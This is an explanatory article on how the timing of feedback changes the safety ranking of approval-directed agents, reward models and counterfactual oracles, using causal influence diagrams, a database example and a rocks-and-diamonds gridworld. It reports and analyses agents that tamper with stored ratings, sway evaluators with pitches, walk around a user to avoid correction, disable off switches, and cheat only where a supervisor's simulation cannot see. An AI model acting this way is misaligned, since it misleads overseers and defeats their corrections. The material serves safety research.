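# How the timing of feedback changes the safety ranking of approval-directed agents, reward modeling and counterfactual oracles

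## Approval, reward models, unread forecasts and the diagrams that compare them

Developers who cannot write down a formula for what they want from an AI system can instead train it on the judgments of an *evaluator*, a person or system that papers also call an overseer, supervisor, rater or user. Proposals differ in what the evaluator judges and when. An *approval-directed agent* picks the action its evaluator would rate highest and does not itself maximize later outcomes. In *reward modeling*, developers fit a model to human feedback and then train an agent to maximize that model's output. A *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system that is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

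Researchers compare such proposals by drawing them as causal diagrams and checking whether the agent could raise its score by influencing the evaluator instead of doing the task. In diagrams from 2019, approval-directed agents look safer than reward-modeled ones because of the timing of feedback. The approval that determines an action's score does not depend on the action's effects, whereas a reward-modeled agent's score depends on feedback that keeps arriving while it acts and that its earlier actions influence. The result changes if the evaluator rates each action after experiencing its effects and the developers finish the reward model before the agent starts to act, making it a *frozen reward model*. The approval-directed agent can then gain by influencing its evaluator, but the reward-modeled agent cannot. This is a *ranking reversal*, in which a changed assumption makes the safer scheme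 the less safe one even though both schemes keep their names.

### The three schemes as first proposed

Paul Christiano set out the approval-directed agent in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of that essay, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Christiano can assume he has hours to think, assistants, powerful computers and "the benefit of hindsight". The quality of Arthur's actions is limited because they must look good to both him and Hugh. A chess move that is strong for reasons Hugh cannot see will get a poor rating. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano included the scheme in a wider class of systems that serve their users' short-term preferences.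 These systems have only as much foresight as their users, and he regarded that limit as part of what makes them robust.

Because that list includes hindsight, the definition doesn't settle when Hugh rates an action or what he has seen by then. Christiano's bridge example shows that this matters, and that knowing the outcome does not by itself make a rating better. Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead give the 1 to whichever action was best on the information available beforehand. Or he could scale his ratings to the stakes. If he rates driving onto a bridge that falls at −200, the expected rating of driving drops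 to 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01, and Arthur waits.

In one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh can rate any action at any time, even long afterwards, and Arthur learns to predict the rating Hugh will eventually enter. Christiano held that Arthur would still not try to manipulate these ratings, but whether that is right depends on how Arthur compares actions. If he forecasts Hugh's mood once and judges every action against that forecast, an action that would put Hugh in a generous mood gains no advantage, because the same forecast applies to all the alternatives. If he scores each action by the rating that would follow from taking it, the generous mood counts in that action's favor. Christiano did list a related danger, which arises only when ratings arrive after the action. Arthur might expect ratings from someone other than Hugh, and acting on that expectation might give that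 person the chance to enter them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns the user's intentions from feedback on behavior. At the same time, a reinforcement learning agent trains on the model's output, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The proposal assumes that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. So the user evaluates results, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to them. This is *hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the evaluator sees a real or simulated result, as opposed to *foresight approval*, which is based on what the evaluator expects an action to lead to.

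Leike and colleagues noted that feedback on results comes too late for outcomes that should never happen even once. They suggested showing users hypothetical scenarios from a generative model of the environment, but warned that these might lack important details or confuse the people watching them. They also discussed agents that maximize only the reward for the current step. Such agents have less to gain from long schemes, but the user must then know which individual actions lead somewhere good and also guard against long-term harm, which is close to Hugh's position.

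*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, and the paper assumes that at least one possible answer would lead to the system's release. The proposed remedy is to hide the answer with some small probability, an event called an erasure. After an erasure, an automated checker waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the operators give the system a score of zero and shut it down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is $I_E R$, where $R$ measures accuracy and $I_E$ equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers cannot raise the score, because an answer is scored for accuracy only if nobody reads it. This protection fails if anything can manipulate the checker. As in reward modeling, the score arrives after the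 outcome, so late feedback alone does not create an incentive to manipulate anyone.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions, its objective and the variables in between. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an example with only three nodes, a system that recommends posts to a user:

- The posts are the *decision node*, by convention a square. The agent chooses its value.
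- The user's opinion is a *chance node*, a circle. The agent does not set it directly.
- Clicks are the *utility node*, a diamond. The agent maximizes its expected value.

Solid arrows represent causal influence. They run from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. Arrows into a decision node are called *information links* and are dotted by convention. They show what the agent knows when it chooses. If the recommender could look up the user's earlier opinions before choosing posts, a dotted arrow would run from those opinions to the posts.

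An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it can influence that variable and would gain by doing so. The formal definition isolates the effect that passes through the variable. Take invented click rates. A calm post gets a click half the time. An angry post heats up the user's opinion and gets a click 60% of the time, so the agent shows the angry post. Now imagine that the user sees the angry post but holds the opinion that a calm post would have left, and that the click rate then falls to 40%. The missing 20 points came through the opinion, so the agent has a control incentive on it. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, there is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

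$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}].$$

Here $U$ is utility, $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ alone responded as though the decision had been $d$.

An analyst can run a first check without knowing the click rates. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a *directed path*, a route that follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no such path exists, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce it, and the real numbers may be different. For example, if heated users clicked no more often than calm ones, the path would remain in the diagram but the incentive would be gone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions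 in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore concludes that an analyst can use a diagram to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, but never to show that it has one.

The check also does not measure how strong an incentive is, so a trivial incentive and an overwhelming one look the same, and the analyst must already know which variables affect which. It misses side effects too. An agent may change a user's opinions every time it acts, yet have no control incentive on them because its score does not depend on them.

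The recommender example also includes a repair that amounts to a frozen reward model. The developers reward the agent for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for real clicks. This removes the path to reward that runs through the user's opinion. With the invented numbers, a model of the original user, before the agent's posts have had any effect, predicts 40% for the angry post and 50% for the calm one, so the agent switches to the calm one. Everitt and colleagues add that the model has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data already contain the effects of earlier posts on that user, the manipulation returns through the data.

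### The timing assumption in the 2019 drawings

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the main proposals for safe advanced AI in this notation. Its diagram of supervised learning, or training on labeled examples, has a question, an answer that the system chooses, a state that represents the correct label, and a reward for matching the answer to the label. No arrow runs from the answer to the state, because the training labels are produced independently of the system. The paper adds in a single sentence that act-based agents share this causal structure, and cites Christiano's essay.

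Omitting the arrow from answer to label is uncontroversial for photographs and captions, because a caption doesn't change what the photograph shows. For an approval-directed agent, the "label" is the evaluator's judgment of each possible action, and the "answer" is an action that may change things, including the evaluator. Omitting the arrow therefore assumes that the judgment was complete before the action could affect it. If the evaluator rates the action afterwards, the diagram needs the arrow, which creates a path from the action through the evaluator's judgment to the reward.

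The same paper gives the example of a system that predicts a stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then gets the maximum score for accuracy. The paper represents this self-fulfilling prophecy by adding an arrow from the answer to the state in the supervised-learning diagram. For counterfactual oracles, Everitt and colleagues remove this path by drawing a second, hypothetical copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer, and attaching the reward to that copy.

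Their reward-modeling diagram has the arrows in place from the start. Write $S_i$ for the state of the world at step $i$, $A_i$ for the action, $D_i$ for the feedback and $\Theta^H$ for the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. The reward and the feedback are then

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}), \qquad D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H),$$

where $M$ is the reward model and $G$ is the process that produces feedback. The first action affects the next state and so the next reward, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, which is how the agent is supposed to earn it. It also affects the feedback that trains the model, $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$. By the path test, the diagram therefore cannot exclude *tampering*, which means changing the recorded feedback or the process behind it instead of doing the task.

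Approval looks safer when the two diagrams are compared, but they differ as much in their assumptions about feedback as in the schemes they show. If the developers collect all the feedback first and then freeze the reward model, every $D_i$ in the reward formula predates the agent's first action, which removes the second path. If the approval diagram is drawn with late ratings, it gains a path of the same kind.

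Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that analysts have a lot of freedom in how they draw a diagram. An accurate diagram needs a directed path from one variable to another whenever an outside change to the first could affect the second. Within that rule, the analyst may merge or split variables. Their basic diagram of reinforcement learning has one node for the state of the world, and a finer version splits off the reward function as something the agent could modify. A reader can distinguish a path through the task from a path through the reward function only in the finer version. The analyst may also omit variables. Everitt and colleagues left the reward model itself out of the reward-modeling diagram to keep it simple, but they could not omit the human's preferences, since these explain why separate pieces of feedback agree with one another. In the diagram for act-based agents, the single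 "state" node inherited from supervised learning has to combine the evaluator's standards, the evaluator's condition at the moment of rating and whatever the evaluator has seen by then.

### Two measures of safety and four assumptions

One scheme can be safer than another in two senses. Its diagram may allow fewer unwanted control incentives, or its training may favor an action with higher true value. If $r(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$ in training and $v(a)$ is its true value to the people the agent serves, training favors the action $a^*$ with the highest $r$, and the second measure of safety is $v(a^*)$.

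These measures can disagree, most plainly for frozen reward models. Freezing removes the path by which an agent's actions reach the feedback, which is an improvement on the first measure, but a user's corrections reach the agent by the same path. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which a new agent was trained from scratch on a frozen reward model. Its score according to the model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Without tampering with anything, the agent had found behavior that the model overrated, and no new feedback arrived to correct the model. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend training the model alongside the agent.

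When people describe feedback as coming "before" or "after" an action, they combine several variables that can vary independently. The table gives the values of these variables in the original proposals.

| | Approval-directed agent | Reward modeling | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the feedback enter the record? | Left open; may be purely hypothetical, or entered later | While the agent acts | After the question resolves |
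| Does the evaluator see the outcome? | Optional | Yes | Yes, through an automated checker |
| Can the agent influence the evaluator? | Yes, if the evaluator views a persuasive proposal or rates late | Yes, through behavior that shapes feedback | Not through readers, since a scored answer has none |
| How far ahead does training make the agent look? | The current action | Many steps | The current answer |

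An evaluator can be influenced even when the rating is recorded early. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano observed that an approval-directed system has an incentive to manipulate ratings when a human looks at its proposed action, but not when it carries the action out. He conceded that training would then favor proposals that distort the judgment of anyone who merely views them, and that some safety researchers regard this as a deal-breaker. Evaluators also don't have to wait to see an outcome, because a simulation can supply one in advance.

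The reward modeling proposal largely leaves out the question of the evaluator's reliability. In the discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post announcing the paper, Wei Dai asked about users whose judgment fails once an AI has heavily modified their surroundings. Leike called the problem important but outside the paper's scope. Dai objected that without an account of how humans are unsafe, it is hard even to define aligning an agent to a single user. The objection matters for any comparison of feedback timing because, if the agent's actions can change the user, ratings given before and after an action may reflect different preferences.

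Even an agent that trains only on its next reward can have a use for tampering if the developers update the reward model at every step. Its action $A_1$ affects the feedback $D_1$, which then helps to set the next reward, $R_2$. If the developers update the model only once a day, feedback on one action cannot alter the next reward, so this agent cannot raise its reward this way.

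## A worked example with three actions and five feedback arrangements

A small example makes these reversals easy to calculate. It is invented for illustration, and its numbers measure nothing real. A company asks an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent has three options:

- *Plain work:* it cleans the database properly. This is worth 6 to the company.
- *A persuasive pitch:* it does a poor job, but describes the job beforehand in terms that make it sound excellent. This is worth 2.
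- *Tampering:* it leaves the database as it is and changes the stored feedback. This is worth 0.

The agent takes whichever action scores highest in training. The true values of the three actions stay the same across the five arrangements, and only how the company collects and stores feedback changes.

### Five ways to score the same three actions

**(a) Forecast approval.** The evaluator works out for herself what each action would lead to and enters her ratings before the agent acts. Her forecasts are correct, so work, pitch and tampering score 6, 2 and 0. Tampering can't help the agent, because the scores are settled before it could touch the record. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a scheme of this kind, which they consider impractical but useful for building intuition. The agent sends a human a written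 description of its next action and acts only after the human has scored it.

**(b) Swayed approval.** The evaluator still rates before any effects occur, but the agent's description now influences her forecast. She expects the job the agent pitched to be worth 8, so the scores are 6, 8 and 0. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *RLHS*. A rating based on foresight is an expected value over the evaluator's beliefs about the world after the interaction, and the AI's output can shift those beliefs. When they trained chatbots on immediate ratings from simulated customers, satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell.

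**(c) Late approval.** The evaluator waits, inspects the database and then rates. The pitch no longer fools her, but the agent can now overwrite her rating with a 10. The scores are 6, 2 and 10. Uesato and colleagues give the general rule for an agent that learns from approval of its own actions and looks only one step ahead. In state $s$ it chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] \big),$$

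where $\delta$ is the evaluator's genuine approval and $c$ is whatever the resulting state adds to the recorded number. Here $\delta$ is 6, 2 and 0, and $c$ is 0, 0 and 10. In a simulated 3D world, Uesato and colleagues found that such agents tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm.

**(d) A frozen reward model.** Before the agent starts, the company trains a model on ratings from evaluators who have seen the results of earlier jobs, then freezes it. The model scores the new job from its results, giving the three actions 6, 2 and 0.

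This arrangement also requires that the agent cannot falsify the model's inputs. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. Freezing the reward function would not prevent this. In the database example, tampering might score 10 here too if the agent could show the frozen model a fake clean database.

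**(e) An updated reward model.** While the agent acts, the model keeps learning from data the agent can alter. It learns from the altered data to award 10 for tampering, so the scores are 6, 2 and 10.

The agent can exploit a model that is still learning without forging anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get 10 by asking the mother. Both answers are sincere, but the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed.

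The agent's choices follow directly from the scores:

| Arrangement | Work | Pitch | Tampering | Agent chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Forecast approval | 6 | 2 | 0 | Work | 6 |
| (b) Swayed approval | 6 | 8 | 0 | Pitch | 2 |
| (c) Late approval | 6 | 2 | 10 | Tampering | 0 |
| (d) Frozen reward model | 6 | 2 | 0 | Work | 6 |
| (e) Updated reward model | 6 | 2 | 10 | Tampering | 0 |

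Three of these arrangements are forms of approval and two are forms of reward modeling, so there are six pairs to compare. Each cell lists the approval scheme's true value first.

| | (d) Frozen reward model | (e) Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Forecast approval | Tie, 6 to 6 | Approval wins, 6 to 0 |
| (b) Swayed approval | Approval loses, 2 to 6 | Approval wins, 2 to 0 |
| (c) Late approval | Approval loses, 0 to 6 | Tie, 0 to 0 |

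The 2019 diagrams correspond to the top right cell. The bottom left cell makes the opposite assumptions about timing and gives the opposite ranking.

### The arrangements as graphs

In the graphs below, "record" means the stored ratings, and "outcome" means everything the action leaves behind, including the state of the files that hold those ratings.

- **(a)** Action → score, record → score, and action → outcome. The record lists a rating for each possible action, and the action determines which rating counts. Nothing the agent does affects the list.
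- **(b)** The same graph with a node for the evaluator's belief: action → belief → record. The agent's description of the job is part of its action.
- **(c)** Graph (a) with one more arrow, outcome → record.
- **(d)** Action → outcome → score, and record → model → score.
- **(e)** Graph (d) with one more arrow, outcome → record.

In graph (a), the only route from action to score is the direct one, so the agent has no control incentive on the record. Adding the belief node creates the route action → belief → record → score, and the extra arrow in graph (c) creates the route action → outcome → record → score. Either addition makes approval rank below the frozen model instead of tying with it.

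Changing one arrow can also reverse a clear win. Swayed approval beats the updated model by 2 to 0. If the company freezes the model, which removes the arrow from outcome to record, approval loses by 2 to 6, even though the approval scheme is unchanged. Moving from the top right cell of the comparison to the bottom left takes two changes, one to each scheme.

An analyst who treats ratings as fixed labels will leave out the belief node, and swayed approval will then pass the path test.

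The arrow from outcome to record combines two effects. The evaluator looks at the database and rates what she finds, and the agent overwrites her rating. If the analyst splits "outcome" into the state of the database and the state of the file, each effect gets its own arrow, and the company can remove the second arrow by locking the file. Late approval then scores 6, 2 and 0, and the agent does the work. The problem in (c) is therefore the agent's access to the record, not the evaluator's seeing the results.

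The graphs alone don't determine how swayed approval ranks against the updated model, since both contain an unwanted route to the score. Approval ranks higher only because a poor cleanup is worth 2 and no cleanup is worth 0.

### How large the pitch effect and the tampering bonus must be

A diagram does not measure how strong an incentive is, so we need numbers to work out when the agent would act on it. Let $p$ be the amount the pitch adds to the evaluator's rating, and let $t$ be the score that tampering puts in the record. The example used $p = 6$ and $t = 10$.

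Under swayed approval the pitch scores $2 + p$, so the agent chooses it when $2 + p > 6$, or $p > 4$. Under late approval and the updated model, the agent tampers when $t > 6$. The top two actions tie at $p = 4$ in the first case and at $t = 6$ in the other two.

The change at these points is abrupt. The company gets 6 when $p = 3.9$ but 2 when $p = 4.1$. Someone testing a mildly persuasive agent could therefore find swayed approval as good as forecast approval, and learn nothing about an agent that is slightly more persuasive.

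The ranking can reverse without any change to the graphs. If $p$ stays at 6 and $t$ drops from 10 to 5, the agent with the updated model goes back to work, and approval loses 2 to 6 instead of winning 2 to 0.

Partial safeguards also have thresholds. Suppose the evaluator sees through the pitch with probability $q$ and then rates it 2. The pitch's expected score is $2 + 6(1-q)$, which exceeds 6 only if $q < 1/3$, so she needs to catch more than a third of the pitches. If tampering succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise scores 0, its expected score is $10s$, and the agent prefers tampering when $s > 0.6$.

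A company may have both weaknesses, an evaluator who believes pitches and a record the agent can alter. Work then scores 6, the pitch 8 and tampering 10, so the agent tampers. Locking the record lowers the score for tampering to 0, so the agent switches to the pitch and the company gets 2. If the company instead shows the evaluator the results but leaves the record open, the agent keeps tampering and the company still gets 0. The agent returns to work only if the company makes both repairs.

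### How far ahead the agent looks

In the table, tampering is equally attractive under late approval and under the updated model. But under late approval, the altered rating is the score for the current action, whereas with an updated model the bonus may come only after the next update. If training multiplies that later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, tampering is worth $10\gamma$ and beats work only when $\gamma > 0.6$.

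*Myopic optimization* trains each action only on its own immediate score, which means setting $\gamma$ to 0. The agent with the updated model then does the work, while the agent under late approval still tampers. The two agents were tied before, but now the one under late approval loses 0 to 6.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for an agent trained with myopic optimization and approval based on the evaluator's foresight. The agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has incentives on all of them. They note that their agent can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well, which is the problem with swayed approval.

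Looking further ahead can also make a weak pitch worthwhile. Suppose a pitch doesn't fool the evaluator today, so it scores 2, which is 4 points less than work, but it makes her slightly more generous, adding 1 point to every later rating. Those extra points are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which exceeds 4 when $\gamma > 0.8$. The one-off threshold of $p > 4$ doesn't account for these later gains.

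*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyzes a similar choice, in which an adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that flatters the user and builds dependence. A more reliant user gives higher approval to the same answer. The adviser cultivates dependence once its discount factor passes a threshold. If the adviser gives up nothing by cultivating dependence, the threshold is 0, so even a shortsighted adviser does it. If reliance brings no extra approval, the threshold is 1 and the adviser has no reason to cultivate it.

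### Whether a frozen model keeps its scores accurate

The frozen model does well in the example because its scores equal the true values. If it overrates the pitch by more than 4 points, the agent chooses the pitch, as it would with a human evaluator who had been swayed. As in the Atari experiment, this can happen without the agent influencing anyone.

Recent language-model experiments show why this assumption is hard to meet. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) fitted a reward on eight features that distinguished human demonstrations from a model's answers, then froze it. The model learned to exploit answer length. Refitting the reward during training let it adapt.

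Correcting a reward model once and freezing it again may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model with examples of exploits from an earlier training run. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of answers to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. In the next run, the agent found mostly different exploits.

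These results favor continued updates, but not letting the agent alter the data. In the refitting experiment, the agent's new answers entered the training data while the human demonstrations stayed the same. In the database example, a company could likewise keep updating its model from ratings stored where the agent cannot reach them. If those ratings were accurate, the scores would be 6, 2 and 0. The updated model fails in the example because the agent can change the model's data, and continued learning alone would not cause the failure.

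### What the two names leave unspecified

The labels "approval" and "reward modeling" overlap, because Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from human scores, a hand-written function or a model built much like a reward model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested learned approval in a small simulated world. The best agent with learned approval showed no reward hacking, but did the intended task far less often than an agent with perfect approval.

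If developers train a model on human forecasts of how actions will turn out, freeze it, and train an agent myopically on its output, they are combining approval with reward modeling. To predict what that agent will do, an analyst needs to know whether its pitches could sway the people who made the forecasts, whether it can alter the model's data or inputs, and how accurately the model scores actions outside its training data. Each scheme's name implies several assumptions about these questions, and in the example those assumptions determine which scheme is safer.

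## A gridworld where the agent can change its reward function

The database example had two kinds of reward model, one frozen and one that the agent could corrupt. Developers may want something in between, a reward function that they can keep correcting while the agent acts. The result depends on whether the agent plans around their corrections. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examined the possibilities in a small simulated grid containing rocks and diamonds.

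### Rocks, diamonds and a mistaken reward

The agent moves one tile at a time and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent's reward is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

Each $\theta$ is a reward parameter that can be +1 or −1. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with these values swapped, so its reward function rewards rocks. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own tile, which flips that parameter's sign when the agent steps on it. The agent starts directly above the user, next to a wall, so the shortest way out crosses the user's tile, though the agent can walk around it.

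The user is relying on two conditions, that the agent doesn't walk around the user and that it doesn't step on the parameter tiles. *Reward-function tampering* means causing such a condition to fail, so evading a correction and flipping a parameter both count as tampering. The definition requires someone to specify which part of the world is the reward function, because otherwise a parameter tile would be just another place where the agent can earn points.

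Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one rock and one diamond. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, each calculated with the parameters at that time. Under the initial parameters, it gets 1 point per step for having the rock in the goal area, and adding the diamond would reduce this to 0. If it first steps on the diamond tile, both parameters are +1 and the two objects together earn 2 points per step. The optimal agent therefore makes both parameters positive and collects both objects, an outcome the user values at 1 − 1 = 0.

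An early correction would not prevent this. After meeting the user, the agent could step on the rock tile and again have two positive parameters.

As in the 2019 reward-modeling diagram, the agent's first action can affect its next reward through a path that bypasses the task. Here, the action does so by changing the reward function ($A_1 \to \theta_2 \to R_2$). Everitt and colleagues therefore claim that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. It would have no reason to if its reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

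*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) includes a similar test in which a language model gets a mock copy of its own training code. One file calculates the model's reward, and another checks whether anyone has altered the first. The model can raise its reward by editing both files.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At step $k$, the agent simulates possible futures and evaluates all of them with the reward function it has at that moment. It maximizes

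$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. Flipping a parameter no longer pays directly, because the agent evaluates the resulting future with the old parameters.

The agent's goal can still change from one step to the next. For example, the agent might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and they distinguish agents that account for it from agents that ignore it.

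An *update-considering* agent predicts what it will do later under each reward function it might have by then, and works backward from the final step to find the best action now. If it crosses the user's tile, it will later collect diamonds, which its current function scores at −1. So it walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The corresponding path is $A_1 \to \theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where the agent calculates $R_3$ with its original parameters. The agent tries to preserve its reward function so that its later actions serve the same goal. In this grid, doing so is worse for the user than ordinary reward maximization, because the agent delivers only the rock, worth −1.

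An *update-ignoring* agent chooses each action as though its current reward function would also govern all its later actions. Future reward functions don't affect the total it is maximizing, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the parameter tiles. It sets out to gather rocks, crosses the user's tile because that is the shortest route, and gathers diamonds from the next step onward.

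This success depends partly on the layout, because the agent neither resists correction nor seeks it. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks.

In an earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) favored the other design. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals. They worried that an agent might replace its original goal with a trivial one. The grid can illustrate this concern too, if the initial reward function is correct and the rock tile, instead of the user, lies on the shortest route. The update-ignoring agent steps on the tile and then collects both rocks and diamonds, while the update-considering agent walks around it and collects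 only diamonds. The safety ranking of the two designs therefore reverses when the initial reward function needs to be protected rather than corrected.

### How the learning algorithm can settle the matter

Developers may unknowingly choose between these designs when they pick a learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what agents learn when something overrides their actions, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their experiments did not involve changing reward functions, so they apply to the rocks and diamonds gridworld only by analogy.

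In one environment, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The Q-learning algorithm values each action as if the best available action will follow it, so it ignores later interference, whether that is an interruption its developers want or the unwanted effect of the whisky. It left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. An evolutionary method, which keeps whichever policies earn the most, disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky.

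A small difference in the update rule between two versions of an algorithm called Sarsa determined whether the agent planned around its supervisor. The version that learns from the action its policy *would* take next behaved like Q-learning, and the version that learns from the action actually carried out behaved like the evolutionary method.

Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the agent cheats in the simulation. Q-learning tried to cheat in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary method found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning earned less, but they considered it arguably preferable because its cheating made the flaw in the reward obvious.

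### Learning what the user intended

An agent can treat future corrections as evidence about its goal instead of ignoring them. In *direct learning*, the agent maximizes the reward function the user intends. It never observes this function, so it infers it from the user's feedback. The agent cannot tamper with its goal because its actions have no causal effect on the intended function.

Suppose a direct learning agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants only diamonds or only rocks. Delivering either has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points per step. After asking the user, it can earn 1 point per step. If it knows the user's answer is trustworthy, it therefore visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

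To judge how reliable feedback is, the agent needs a model of how feedback relates to the user's intentions. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so cannot learn it from experience. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that programmers may be tempted to have the agent estimate the intended reward from the feedback so far, then use that estimate to evaluate all its simulated futures. This mistake produces an update-ignoring agent, because the simulations omit whatever the agent would learn along the way.

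A *counterfactual reward function* is the function the user would have taught if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user changes the parameters can predict that the user would have set them to favor diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, whether or not it visits the user. The agent gains nothing by flipping a real parameter, because the hypothetical parameters stay the same. Counterfactual oracles apply the same idea to forecasts.

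Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize whatever reward someone *will* write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing this if the instruction refers to what someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on.

The method was tested on a grid version of the career example. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. Until it asks a parent, its reward is an equal mix of the two. When both parents would answer "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking and takes the money. It scores 4.9 by its own mixed reward but −0.1 by the doctor's reward. The counterfactual agent works out what the mother would say and goes straight to the stethoscope, scoring 0.9.

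When the parents may disagree, the comparison depends on the developers' choice of safe policy. The counterfactual agent's safe policy visits the mother, so her answer counts as correct by definition. The standard agent asks the father, who is nearer, and averages 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. If the safe policy visited the father, his answer would count as correct instead.

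A counterfactual agent can also ignore real corrections. Suppose it breaks something and the user objects. Under the safe policy, nothing would have broken and the user would not have objected, so the objection may not affect the agent's reward function.

### What the guarantees assume, and what they leave open

The guarantees for these designs rest on assumptions about the reward function that Everitt and colleagues express as missing arrows:

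- *It is private.* The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- *It is uninformative.* The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise, an update-considering agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- *It is state-based.* It rewards states of the world, and not the values of the parameters themselves. If it also paid a point whenever the diamond parameter was +1, even an update-ignoring agent would have a reason to flip that parameter.

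Under all three assumptions, the only aim an update-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. An update-ignoring agent has no such aim as long as the function is private and state-based. The function need not be uninformative, because the agent plans as though it will never observe later reward functions. The counterfactual design needs all three assumptions, and direct learning needs corresponding ones about the user's feedback. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions.

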